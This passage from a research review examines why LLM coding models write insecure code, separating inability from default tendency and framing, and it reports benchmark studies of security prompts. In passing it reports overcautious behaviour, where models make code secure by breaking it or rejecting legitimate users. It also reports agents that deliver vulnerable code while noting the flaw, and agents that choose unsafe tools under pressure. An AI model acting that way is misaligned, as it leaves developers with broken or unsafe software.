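For the band from −1 to 2, r is 1.5, a′ is about 1.95 and A is about 1.11. A model with a propensity of −2 is one unit below the band. The rising curve gives σ(−1.95), about 0.125, and the falling curve gives almost 1, so the probability of success is 1.11 × 0.125, or about 0.14. A model with a propensity of 0.5 succeeds with probability 1. At either end of the band, the probability is about 0.55, close to the 50% chance of success that marks the difficulty of an ordinary test question.

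To estimate a model's propensity, they give it many questions with known bands and find the θ that makes its results most probable. If pᵢ(θ) is the probability of success on question i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, they maximise

ℓ(θ) = Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ(θ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ(θ))].

Suppose a model fails the question with the band from −1 to 2 and passes another with the band from −3 to 1, again with slope 1. The probability of these two results is about 0.77 for θ = −2, 0.45 for θ = −1 and 0.04 for θ = 0. The best estimate is close to −2, although two questions are far too few to make it reliable.

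The method can go wrong if a model fails a question for a reason unrelated to its propensity. It assumes that a model whose propensity θ is at the centre of a question's band always succeeds, so one careless error rules out that value of θ. The questions therefore have to be easy enough that failures reflect propensity rather than a lack of ability.

### Testing the propensity model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four traits: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They generated about 350 easy multiple-choice questions for each trait. GPT-4.1 assigned each question a band on a scale from −3 to 3, using a written description of every level. Twelve models then answered the questions without a system prompt and under seven system prompts that ranged from extreme bias in one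 direction to extreme bias in the other.

The correlation between the bias in the prompt and the estimated propensity was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and trait, with introversion the main exception. The scale therefore responds to a deliberate change, but the prompts included instructions on how to choose, so the result partly reflects how well the models follow instructions.

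The results for Llama 3.2, the smallest model, show how much an estimate can depend on the system prompt. Without one, the model scored −2.79 on risk, strongly risk-seeking. It scored 1.33 with a prompt asking for no preference, and only −0.27 with one asking for the most extreme risk-seeking. The curve fitted the answers under both prompts poorly, so these two estimates may partly reflect trouble with the questions.

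The next test used 360 questions from two other datasets. Each question came with a passage, but half of the passages did not contain the answer, so a model had to detect when it was missing. For each question, a classifier predicted whether a model would get it right. One version of the classifier used 18 ratings of the abilities that the question required, and another also used the question's band for ultracrepidarianism. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding the band raised the average AUROC from 0.67–0.69 to 0.69–0.70, depending on the system prompt.

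They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams. When the classifier had trained on questions from all six, adding propensity bands made no significant difference. When it had to predict results on a benchmark left out of its training, the bands raised the AUROC by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of 12 models (p = 0.007).

These gains are small, and the classifiers used the bands of the questions, not the propensities estimated for the models. The results support the idea that propensity demands help predict success on new tasks, but provide weaker support for the paper's broader claim that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicts behaviour on another.

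### Caution in security

The curve from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues can illustrate secure coding, although they did not test it. Suppose the login function's band runs from −1 to 2 on a hypothetical scale of caution. A model at −2 usually joins the user's input directly into the query and has a 14% chance of writing code that is both secure and working. A model at 3 has the same 14% chance because it is too cautious. It might reject every name that contains an apostrophe, which would stop the attack from the first section but also lock out users with names like O'Brien.

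*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* includes two real examples. In one, the model received written security requirements for a function and limited the size of the input the function would accept. When a security test entered 10¹⁵ to provoke an endless loop, the function rejected the number at once. In the other, similar requirements led the model to write a login that refused any request with unfamiliar fields. One of the security tests could not log in and ended without a result, so the researchers could not assess that code's security. The version written without a security reminder worked, and none of the attacks on it succeeded. The test cannot show whether the strict login was too cautious, because that depends on what real users' software sends.

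For a parameterised query, more caution seems unlikely to do harm. The band then has no upper limit, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prove that as U grows, the two-sided curve turns into the ordinary capability curve. On such a task, the pattern of successes and failures cannot show whether θ represents caution or skill. Separating them requires changing one without the other, for example with a prompt that encourages caution but supplies no knowledge.

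No existing scale seems to fill this gap. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) covers 28 propensities with 8,376 questions, but none of these propensities is secure coding. The closest are conscientiousness, risk aversion and "security", a value from research on human values. Cybersecurity appears only as a setting for some questions, such as a cooperativeness question about whether a server should coordinate its firewall with other servers during an attack. The risk-aversion scale measures choices between safe and uncertain outcomes, so a high score would not show that a model parameterises its queries.

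The battery is also at an early stage, and Romero and colleagues have not yet used it to estimate any model's propensity. They had GPT-4o write each question for an intended band and GPT-5.1 independently judge the band. The intended and judged bands matched exactly for 30.5% of questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

### A quick demo, an order and a warning

Some requests make it harder to say what counts as a tendency toward insecure code. Suppose a developer asks for a quick demo of the login page for a meeting tomorrow, and the model builds the query by joining strings in 80 of 100 answers, compared with 60 of 100 for the plain request. Each rate measures the model's propensity under that request, and the 20-point difference is an effect of framing. Whether the demo answers are mistakes is a separate question. A demo with invented users on one laptop may need no protection,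 but a parameterised query would have taken no extra effort, and people often reuse demo code. *GoodVibe* notes that generated code often enters larger projects with little modification.

An explicit order is a different case. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) includes a system prompt that instructs an agent to trust the login checks already made by a gateway, the service through which requests arrive, and adds, "Do NOT add additional auth validation." An agent that obeys leaves out a check it could have written, so it fits the definition of propensity under that order. This is evidence about how the agent follows instructions, but not about its default behaviour. The order might even be reasonable if the gateway is reliable and cannot be bypassed.

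A model might also write a query that joins user input directly into the SQL string, then add a note that production code should use parameters. The model recognised the flaw, so it didn't simply miss an unstated requirement. Habit or a priority on finishing quickly could explain why it still delivered vulnerable code. An evaluator should record the code and the warning separately, because a developer who reads the warning can fix the query, but an automated process that copies only the code will install the flaw.

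### The dispute over unstated requirements

If a developer never mentions security and the model joins user input directly into an SQL query, it is debatable whether the model has failed. One argument that it has failed is that every request leaves out most requirements. Yang and colleagues observe that developers expect a model to fill the gaps with common sense, as a person would. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, which includes meeting "implicit standards and preferences" that a user might not mention even when asked about their goals. A developer who wants a login page presumably wants it to keep strangers out, but one who has never heard of SQL injection cannot ask for protection against it.

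The opposing argument is that the right protection often depends on facts the model lacks, such as whether a gateway has already checked the user. An unrequested check can slow a program down or break it. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and suggest that Claude point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. However, that advice concerns bugs in the user's existing code and applies less clearly to a flaw the model is about to introduce.

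Yang and colleagues' results give developers a reason to state what they need. After model updates, accuracy was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% on unstated requirements as on stated ones. But listing every requirement does not solve the problem, because accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as prompts grew longer.

Whether a missing safeguard counts as the model's failure probably depends mostly on how much effort the safeguard takes and how widely it applies. Parameterised queries take little effort and suit almost any program that puts a user's input into a query, so it is reasonable to count their absence as a failure. A limit on login attempts is more debatable, since another part of the system may already enforce one, and mentioning it may be enough. The measured propensity does not depend on who is responsible for the result. If 60 of 100 plain requests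 produce the joined query, that is the model's default behaviour.

### What each explanation predicts

Inability, a default tendency and framing lead to different expectations when a tester changes one thing at a time:

| Test | Inability | Default tendency | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with the same prompt | Almost no secure, working answers | Some secure answers, or very few if the tendency is strong | A mix that depends on the wording used |
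| Security reminder | Little change | More secure answers | More secure answers if the reminder outweighs the original wording |
| Oracle hint | Little change if the model cannot implement the defence | A large improvement | An improvement, perhaps no larger than from rewording |
| Self-review | Misses the flaw or cannot repair it | Finds and repairs the flaw | Finds and repairs it once the misleading wording is gone |
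| Neutral rewording | Little change | Little change | A clear change in either direction |
| Stronger model | Fewer flaws as skill improves | Perhaps no improvement | Depends on how sensitive the new model is to wording |

A model that never writes secure code in repeated attempts may be unable to, or it may have a strong habit of writing the insecure version. By the approximation in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the true success rate after K failures and no successes could still be as high as about 3/K, at 95% confidence, or about 2.3% for 128 failures. Such a habit could keep the rate below that limit even in a model that would write the secure version if someone named the weakness.

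Security reminders have produced very different results. Blain and Noiseux's security prompt had little effect, and they concluded that the flaws come from patterns learned in training rather than from a failure to follow instructions. But the prompt would also have had little effect if the models were unable to write safe code. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), six commercial models gave safe code 84.3% of the time when the prompt asked for it, a substantial increase over the plain prompt. Guidance on the weaknesses relevant to each task raised the rate to 95.4%. The models could evidently write safe code for most of these tasks, but the guidance could have added the extra 11 points either by supplying knowledge they lacked or by directing their attention to weaknesses they already knew about.

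Self-review is similarly ambiguous, since a model may recognise a flaw that it lacked the skill to avoid. Rewording a prompt may make the task easier or harder without anyone noticing, so a change in the result is not necessarily due to framing.

A weaker model and a stronger one differ in many ways at once, including their training data and how they follow instructions. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents under pressure choose unsafe tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to how often they did so. In Yang and colleagues' study, however, o3-mini met about a fifth more unstated requirements than Llama 3.3. An improvement in a stronger model could therefore come from greater skill, a safer default or both.

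Running several tests on the same model and tasks can rule out more explanations. Suppose a reminder and a neutral rewording change almost nothing, but an oracle hint raises the secure-and-working rate from 40% to 90%. This shows that the model can implement the defence on most tasks, and that framing is unlikely to be the cause of the insecure code, at least for the wordings tried. Either the model cannot identify the threat without help, or it has a default that a general reminder does not change. Asking it to list the security requirements first would help distinguish these two explanations. The answer may differ between SQL injection and integer overflow for the same model.

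## What happens when the prompt asks for secure code

The simplest way to find out whether a model can write safer code than it does by default is to ask for it. If the model uses a parameterised query in a login function only after the developer adds "make sure this is secure", it could already write one. Researchers have tried this on many models and tasks. The request changed almost nothing in some experiments, and in one it nearly doubled the number of solutions that were both secure and working.

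### What a successful reminder proves

The inference from a reminder to an ability rests on four premises:

- Given a plain request, the model often writes code that works but is insecure.
- Given the same tasks with a security reminder, it more often writes code that is both secure and working.
- The reminder contains no information about the weakness or the defence.
- Nothing else differs between the two runs.

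If these hold, the model could have avoided some of its original failures, so inability does not explain those failures. As with the hint in the login example, the gain is a minimum count of avoidable failures, since a better prompt might prevent more.

A model may be able to write secure code even if a security reminder doesn't change its output, because the reminder may have been too vague. And if the model makes its code secure only by breaking it, the result doesn't show that the model can write secure code that works.

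Many prompts do more than remind, which breaks the premise about information. Success with such a prompt is still evidence of ability, but of a narrower one:

| What the prompt adds | Example | What secure, working code then shows |
|---|---|---|
| A security reminder | "Follow best security practices" | The model can find the weakness and implement a defence once asked to consider security |
| A list to choose from | Descriptions of common weaknesses | It can pick out the relevant weakness and implement a defence |
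| An oracle hint | "Pay attention to CWE-89" | It can implement a defence once it knows the weakness |
| A named defence | "Use parameterised queries" | It can implement that defence when told to |

A more detailed prompt may therefore produce better code while revealing less about what the model would have thought of by itself.

### One added sentence

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test of a bare reminder to write secure code. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks of different sizes: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a large part of a project. The specifications describe only what the code should do. Hidden functional tests check the result, and a hidden security test attacks the running program.

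They then gave four models the same 450 tasks and added a sentence asking for an implementation that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Each cell in the table gives the result without the sentence and then with it.

| Model | Working | Secure and working | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
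| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 76% → 73% |

For three of the models, all four premises hold reasonably well. The reminder names no weakness, the tasks are identical, and the share of working code hardly changed. Without the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but vulnerable code on 64.4% of tasks. Its gain of 21.5 points with the reminder is a third of that, so at least roughly a third of its vulnerable solutions came from its default behaviour rather than inability.

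The code for most tasks remained insecure even with the reminder, and Wu and colleagues take this to suggest that the models lack secure-coding knowledge. But they did not try an oracle hint, so the remaining failures could come from missing knowledge or from a reminder that didn't lead the models to consider the right threat.

Results by type of weakness give some idea of whether insecure code reflects a model's propensity or its capability. With the reminder, the three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, file path handling, and deserialization, which means turning stored data back into program objects. One deserialization task asks for a Java class that imports an archive of YAML files, a common text format for settings. Given the plain specification, Kimi-K3 read the files with `new Yaml().load(text)`, which lets an uploaded file choose which Java classes the program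 creates. Kimi-K3 wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 functional tests, but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's `SafeConstructor` instead and passed all the tests. A model that can already use the library only has to account for the possibility that the file comes from an attacker, and a reminder can prompt it to do so.

The reminder did little to prevent information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold, or server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses it should not contact, such as internal machines. Preventing these flaws requires someone to decide which data is private and which destinations are off limits. "Be secure" doesn't specify either, and the specification may not contain the facts needed to decide.

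DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point, which looks more like inability. Security experts audited 20 of each model's failed runs from the main experiment. They found the largest gaps in basic defences in DeepSeek's runs, including calls to the wrong version of a library and validation "in name only". GPT-5.6 Sol, which gained the most from the reminder, had often reproduced a project's original code from memory, along with its vulnerability. A reminder could plausibly interrupt that habit, but it couldn't give DeepSeek knowledge of a library that it lacked. Twenty runs per model is a small sample, though, and the experts did not set out to explain the effect of the reminder.

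### BaxBench and reasoning models

A security reminder also helped some models more than others on BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which models write web application backends. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. The benchmark runs functional tests on each generated program, then attacks it with exploits that security experts wrote. It has three prompt levels: one with no mention of security, one with a reminder, and one that names the weaknesses to avoid.

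Andročec (2026) reports in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* that the reminder improved results for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, but not for other models. This is likely because a reminder sets a goal without saying how to reach it. A reasoning model can first work out which attacks matter for the application, while other models start writing code immediately. If so, a failed reminder is weaker evidence of inability for a non-reasoning model than for a reasoning model.

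Scores on the benchmark have risen since the first evaluation, in which roughly half of the working backends were open to attack. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It wrote working code on 81% of tasks and secure, working code on 60%, so about 26% of its working code was insecure. The figures aren't fully comparable, because von Arx and colleagues left out exploits that exhaust a server's memory or processing time. They found that many of these exploits targeted behaviour the task had never specified.

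Von Arx and colleagues also had a language model write new tests and exploits for the same 28 applications. The new exploits marked more than twice as many solutions as insecure as the experts' exploits had. A manual audit of all 71 found only one unsound, so most of the extra findings are probably real. On AutoBaxBench, their set of 40 new applications, the same Claude model still produced working code 83% of the time, but code that was both working and secure only 36% of the time. They compare models rather than prompts, but their results matter for the reminder experiments because a prompt that appears to have fixed a program may only have fixed the flaws that a given set of exploits can detect.

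### Naming the weakness in a real project

SusVibes, the benchmark of real open-source projects that Kabanov used, includes an oracle hint. To build the benchmark, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2026) found changes in Python projects that fixed a known vulnerability, went back to the version just before each fix, and deleted the feature that contained the flaw. A language model then wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. The 186 requests cover 79 types of weakness. The reference solutions change an average of 175 lines, in projects that average 236,000 lines.

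The functional tests come from the project, and the security tests come from the fix. Each security test had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code. Such a test can still reject a secure solution that differs from the original developer's, so five software engineers reviewed the tests and rewrote those that depended too much on the original fix.

Zhao and colleagues tried three prompts with Claude 4 Sonnet running in SWE-agent. All three included a reminder to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". The second also included descriptions of the 79 weaknesses and an instruction to choose the most relevant ones before coding. The third added an oracle hint.

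| Prompt | Working | Secure and working | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79.3% |
| Reminder, agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71.0% |
| Reminder and oracle hint | 55.4% | 15.1% | 72.7% |

The 11.8% is not a default rate, because the agent had already received a security reminder, even though the feature requests themselves contain nothing about security. Zhao and colleagues report no run without the reminder, so their results cannot show its effect.

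The percentages correspond to 22, 27 and 28 secure, working solutions. Gains of five or six tasks out of 186 are small enough that chance could account for much of them.

When the agent chose likely weaknesses first, the number of working solutions also fell, from 106 to 93, and the number that worked but were vulnerable fell from 84 to 66. On net, there were 18 fewer vulnerable solutions, but only five more secure ones and 13 more broken ones. More tasks changed groups than these net figures show, because some solutions that had been secure under the reminder also stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent focused on security and overlooked functional requirements or edge cases.

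The insecure share fell from 79% to 71%, but solutions that stopped working can account for about three of those eight points. If 13 vulnerable solutions had broken and none had become secure, the share would still have fallen to 76%. With the oracle hint, only three working solutions were lost, and nearly all of the improvement came from additional secure ones.

The agent also often listed the right type of weakness and then left it in the code. Its lists included 67% of the correct types when the resulting code was secure and working, and 56% when the code worked but was vulnerable. These figures overstate how well the agent understood the danger, because it listed about seven types per task, while the average task involved only 1.1, and a list that long will sometimes include the right type by luck.

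In one SusVibes task, the agent had to write the function in Django, a web framework, that checks a password against its stored hash. If an account had no usable password, the agent's version returned immediately, so an attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist. The secure version runs a fake check so that both cases take about the same time. To write it, a programmer has to know that timing is a risk and also see how the rest of the login code behaves when a username doesn't exist.

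With the oracle hint, a single line naming the weakness, 73% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions were still insecure. For this model and these tasks, that is better evidence of inability than a failed reminder would be, because the agent no longer had to find the weakness. It isn't conclusive, because the hint didn't explain how to defend against the weakness. The result also may not apply to current models, since Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025.

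### When security costs function

Other experiments show the same trade-off even with a strong model and easier tasks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested the coding agent Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, five times each. One prompt asked the agent to verify that its code worked as specified, and the other asked for code that was both functional and secure, without naming any weakness.

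The security prompt raised the share of secure code from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working code from 94.2% to 88.8%. As a result, the share of code that was both secure and working rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%. Reporting only the insecure share of working code, which fell from 8% to 1%, would make the prompt look much more effective than it was.

The paper's own method, SecGent, got Sonnet 5.5 to produce code that was both secure and working 93.3% of the time. The model could therefore do both on most of the tasks where the general instruction had made it give up function for security.

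*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* found that written security requirements had a similar effect on BaxBench. The share of working solutions that withstood every exploit rose from 65% without a reminder to 86% with the requirements. But the number of secure, working solutions rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28, which implies that the number of working solutions fell from about 26 to 21. When a coding agent wrote the programs, the number of secure, working solutions fell from 16 to 15 in one framework and from 18 to 16 in another. With so few tasks, none of these differences in secure, working solutions is statistically significant. The 86% may also be somewhat too high, because more of the programs written to the requirements rejected the inputs that the exploits need.

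By contrast, the reminder that Wu and colleagues used barely reduced functional correctness. Their detailed specifications may explain this. The description of a single function runs to about 250 lines and covers inputs, errors and side effects, so it shows which behaviour a model must preserve when it adds a check. A SusVibes request is a short note in the style of a bug report. It leaves unclear how strict an agent told to be careful can be, and an agent that is too strict can fail the functional tests.

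### Naming the defences

Andročec tested a much more explicit prompt on complete applications. He wrote 100 specifications, from small utilities to platforms with several kinds of user, and had two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, build each one twice. One prompt described only the application, and the other added a paragraph of requirements based on the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of risks to web applications. The requirements included using parameterised queries, hashing passwords with bcrypt or Argon2, setting security headers, and keeping secrets out of the code.

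Several scanners then examined all 400 applications. The paragraph reduced the average number of findings from 20.2 to 13.2 for Claude Code and from 20.0 to 13.8 for Codex. Adjusted for application size and language, the reduction was about a third. High-severity findings in the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54.

This result shows that the agents could implement many of the defences when told to, and that they left them out by default. It doesn't show that they would have thought of the defences themselves, because the paragraph names them. Still, models this capable are unlikely to have left out a parameterised query or a security header because they didn't know about it.

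The prompt also changed what the agents built. Applications declared about twice as many outside packages. The average rose from 3.2 to 6.3 for Claude Code and from 3.0 to 6.5 for Codex. Some of these packages had no purpose. Twenty of the specifications for Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript on servers, described applications with no users or accounts. The agents built 38 pairs of applications from these specifications, and 36 of the applications built with the security paragraph declared a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it. The agents seem to have read some of the requirements as features to add.

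Each extra package can bring in known vulnerabilities. High-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, so total high-severity findings went up even though the agents' own code improved. A session store, a database driver, and the password-hashing library bcrypt accounted for all the warnings from newly added packages. Of the 79 Node.js applications that needed such functions and whose prompts included the security paragraph, 12 used only alternatives that do the same job without the vulnerable build tools, such as bcryptjs. Those 12 had no high-severity warnings, while the other 67 averaged 5.1 each. Andročec suggests naming the packages in the prompt as well as the functions they should provide. He noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, and the agents chose the packages themselves, so the suggestion still needs its own test.

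The experiment's only functional test was whether each application started, which 386 of the 400 did, so it cannot give a secure-and-working rate. Andročec also did not confirm that any finding was exploitable. The security prompt was longer and asked for more, and he notes that a neutral paragraph of the same length would help separate the effect of its security content from the effect of extra instructions.

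### Letting a program write the security prompt

Researchers at Stanford automated the search for a good instruction. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, began with ordinary coding requests that had led a model to write code with a Semgrep finding. To collect more of them, they had a language model rephrase each request repeatedly, and they kept a new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability

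min(1, p(x′)/p(x)),

where p is the estimated chance that the request leads to vulnerable code. A rephrasing that fails as often as the original, or more often, always replaces it. One that fails half as often replaces it half the time. The chain of rephrasings therefore drifts towards requests that cause trouble while still exploring different situations, and it produced a set of 80,000.

They used this set to improve the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request. A language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt after reading the vulnerable code and Semgrep's findings, and the procedure kept the versions that worked best. On new requests, the optimised prompts reduced the vulnerability rate by up to 48%, depending on the model, while the share of code that passed unit tests stayed about the same. The prompts also improved results on 203 tasks taken from real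 conversations between developers and coding agents, which were not used in the optimisation.

The paper compares these prompts with simpler ones, two of which have misleading labels. The "Secure" instruction asks for production code without debugging traces but never mentions security, so it changes only the framing of the task. The paper describes the "CWE" instruction as giving the model information about the weakness under test. As printed in the appendix, however, it says only that static analysis will check the code and that the model should write secure code, which makes it a security reminder rather than an oracle hint. The paper's headline result is that frontier models still wrote vulnerable code 23% of the time when told which weaknesses to avoid. Given the printed wording, this result is better evidence about the effect of reminders than about the effect of naming weaknesses.

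The 23% also comes from requests the researchers selected for their tendency to produce flaws, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary requests do. The reduction of up to 48% is more informative, but Semgrep supplied both the feedback and the final score, so part of the gain may come from avoiding the patterns Semgrep looks for. Attacking the running programs or checking the code with a second analyser would show how much of the reduction remains under a different test.

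Einstein and colleagues did not retrain the models, so each secure solution was one the model could already write with the right instructions. But those instructions contained advice drawn from thousands of failures, so they supplied knowledge much as an oracle hint or a named defence would. The secure solutions therefore don't show that the model could have spotted the threat unaided.

In a further test, the researchers sent Semgrep's findings back to the model with the line number and asked for a new version, up to 36 times. With the simpler prompts, Semgrep still flagged some code after 30 attempts. This looks like inability, because the model had been told where the problem was, but Semgrep may also have been flagging something the task required.

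### Why the effects vary so much

Results vary partly because some studies start with more flaws to remove. *CodeAssay* (2026) gave seven models 185 general programming tasks and found that a security-focused prompt did not consistently reduce analyser findings. Findings in GPT-4o's code fell from 24 to 15, while low-severity findings in Gemini 2.5 Flash's code rose from 0 to 20. The paper says that its two analysers cannot establish whether security improved. Even GPT-4o's code had only about one finding for every eight tasks at first, so the prompt had little to improve. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, about three-quarters of the working code was vulnerable at first, which left far more room for improvement.

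The kind of flaw probably matters more. Andročec cites one study of short programs in which security prompts substantially reduced weaknesses. In another study he cites, covering five models and four languages, they changed which weaknesses appeared but did not significantly change how many. Most of the improvement in his own experiment came from security headers, cookie settings and error messages, which a single function doesn't have. An agent that builds an application from scratch chooses all these settings, so a list of requirements can guide its choices. An agent that adds a feature to an existing project inherits most of them, so its mistakes are more often in the program's logic, as in the Django password check.

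This may also explain why the same paragraph helped large applications somewhat less. It reduced findings by about 40% in the two simpler groups of specifications and by 26% to 30% in the two more complex ones. Headers and cookies need to be set only once in an application of any size, but more code leaves more room for other mistakes. The difference between the groups is uncertain, though.

The size of a task alone doesn't reliably predict whether a model will write secure, working code. On SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent did so on 15.4% of tasks that needed changes to one file, but on only 3.0% (one of 33) of those that needed changes to more than two. Much of that drop came from code that didn't work. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, by contrast, the secure-and-working rate stayed level or rose as models rebuilt more of the project. They suggest that a model filling a gap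 in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure, including whatever led to the original flaw, whereas a model designing a whole module can choose its own checks.

Differences between models are large too, as the contrast between GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows. The older models that Blain and Noiseux tested improved by only four points with a security prompt, but newer models don't always respond strongly either. The four models Kabanov tested were all released in 2026, and a reminder raised their SusVibes scores by no more than eight points, compared with 15 to 21 for the three responsive models that Wu and colleagues tested. The tasks, tests and models all differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompt's wording. "Follow good security practice" may lead a model to apply a few familiar habits, while "free of any plausible vulnerabilities" may lead it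 to search for flaws. Running both prompts on the same model and tasks would show whether the wording matters.

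## How wording and context that do not mention security change the code

A prompt can affect how secure the code is without mentioning security. For example, a developer might tell an agent that a login page is for production, say who will use it, or ask for it inside a project full of careless code. The requested function is the same each time, so it can't explain a change in the share of secure answers.

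### Defining framing

Prompt framing is wording or context that changes the output while the requested function stays the same. Context includes everything the model receives with the request, such as a system prompt or project files. Two prompts x and x′ request the same function if the same programs satisfy both, so the same functional tests apply to both. Let s(x) be the share of answers that would be both secure and working if a model answered x very many times. The framing effect of changing x to x′ is s(x′) − s(x), provided x′ adds no knowledge about the weakness or the defence.

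Some edits to a prompt change the task itself. Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, deleted one grammatical unit at a time from 150 coding requests, which gave 12,960 variants across three programming languages. Three open models tended to write less secure code when the deleted words stated a condition or a limit. But deleting "only if the account is active" from a login request changes what the function should do, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of framing.

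Context can also supply security knowledge, for instance when a nearby file contains the right check. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) separated this from other effects of context by building 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities and varying only the project code that accompanied each request. Security-themed code from an unrelated project changed the rate of secure, working code by 0.3 percentage points. Removing a relevant safeguard lowered the rate by 3.9 to 8.1 points, and replacing the safeguard with irrelevant code of the same length lowered it almost as much. The models evidently benefited mainly from the safeguard's content, not from the context's length or security theme.

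Finally, results vary by chance even when the prompt stays the same. If a model writes the login function securely 40% of the time, two batches of 100 answers to the same prompt can easily differ by 10 percentage points, and about one pair in 20 will differ by 14 or more. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a one-character edit can flip code from secure to vulnerable, but running an unchanged prompt again can do the same.

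### An audit of 200 applications

The most detailed evidence on framing comes from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). In vibe coding, a person describes an application and an agent writes nearly all of it. The researchers searched GitHub for traces of two coding agents, Claude Code and Lovable, and kept 9,041 applications that an agent had started and in which agents had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web applications that anyone could visit, and the researchers audited a random sample of 200.

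Two auditing agents, each working with two sets of security instructions, produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another agent looked for a workable attack on each, which cut the list to 1,287, and two of the researchers confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities by hand. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical in severity.

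They then read the code, its history and its comments to work out how each vulnerability had arisen. This gave eight failure modes in three classes:

| Class | Failure mode | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory defects (160) | Incomplete change | 110 | A new access check covers new routes but not 11 older ones |
| | Forgotten obligation | 50 | A login skips the password check, which a comment marks as still to do |
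| Objective defects (274) | Design for a demo | 174 | The browser stores access tokens with no real encryption, "for demo" |
| | Side effect of a fix | 100 | A login bypass works around an error |
| Knowledge defects (752) | Hidden security rule | 658 | A page displays outside text without making it safe |
| | Step left to the user | 72 | Database backups end up in a public repository |
| | Hallucination | 13 | The code calls an encryption function that does not exist |
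| | Insecure instruction | 9 | Project notes tell the agent to disguise a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

Knowledge defects make up 63.4% of the total, but the label is misleading, so this share does not show that most of these vulnerabilities come from inability. Only the hallucinations clearly involve a false belief about the technology. An agent that follows an insecure instruction may know that it is insecure, and one that leaves a step to the user may assume that the user knows what to do.

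The largest group by far, the hidden security rules, consists of requirements that the request did not state and the code does not meet. A model could break such a rule because it never learned the rule or because it does not apply it unasked. Deng and colleagues inferred the causes from what the agents produced and did not test what the agents knew. The comments in the code may also have influenced how the defects were classified. Weak encryption with the comment "for demo" counts as an objective defect, but the same code without the comment could easily be classified as a knowledge defect.

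### Replaying 70 vulnerabilities

To find out what makes these flaws more or less likely, Deng and colleagues recreated the situations in which 70 of them had arisen. The sample covered every failure mode except hallucination, which is hard to reproduce. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the flaw, wrote a request for the same feature, and let an agent build it. They judged by hand whether the new code had the same or a similar vulnerability.

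The baseline used GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its family, with a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing from the baseline. Each of the eight configurations was run three times on each of 70 targets, for 210 runs per configuration and 1,680 in total.

| Configuration | Flaw returned | Memory (of 51) | Objective (of 69) | Knowledge (of 90) |
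|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 (25.7%) | 10 | 26 | 18 |
| "Ready for production" | 23 (11.0%) | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Added security instructions | 25 (11.9%) | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| "Write well-structured code" | 48 (22.9%) | 8 | 19 | 21 |
| "Review your changes" | 50 (23.8%) | 9 | 22 | 19 |
| Stronger model (Sol) | 55 (26.2%) | 12 | 20 | 23 |
| Weaker model (Luna) | 83 (39.5%) | 15 | 29 | 39 |
| Detailed professional prompt | 96 (45.7%) | 20 | 38 | 38 |

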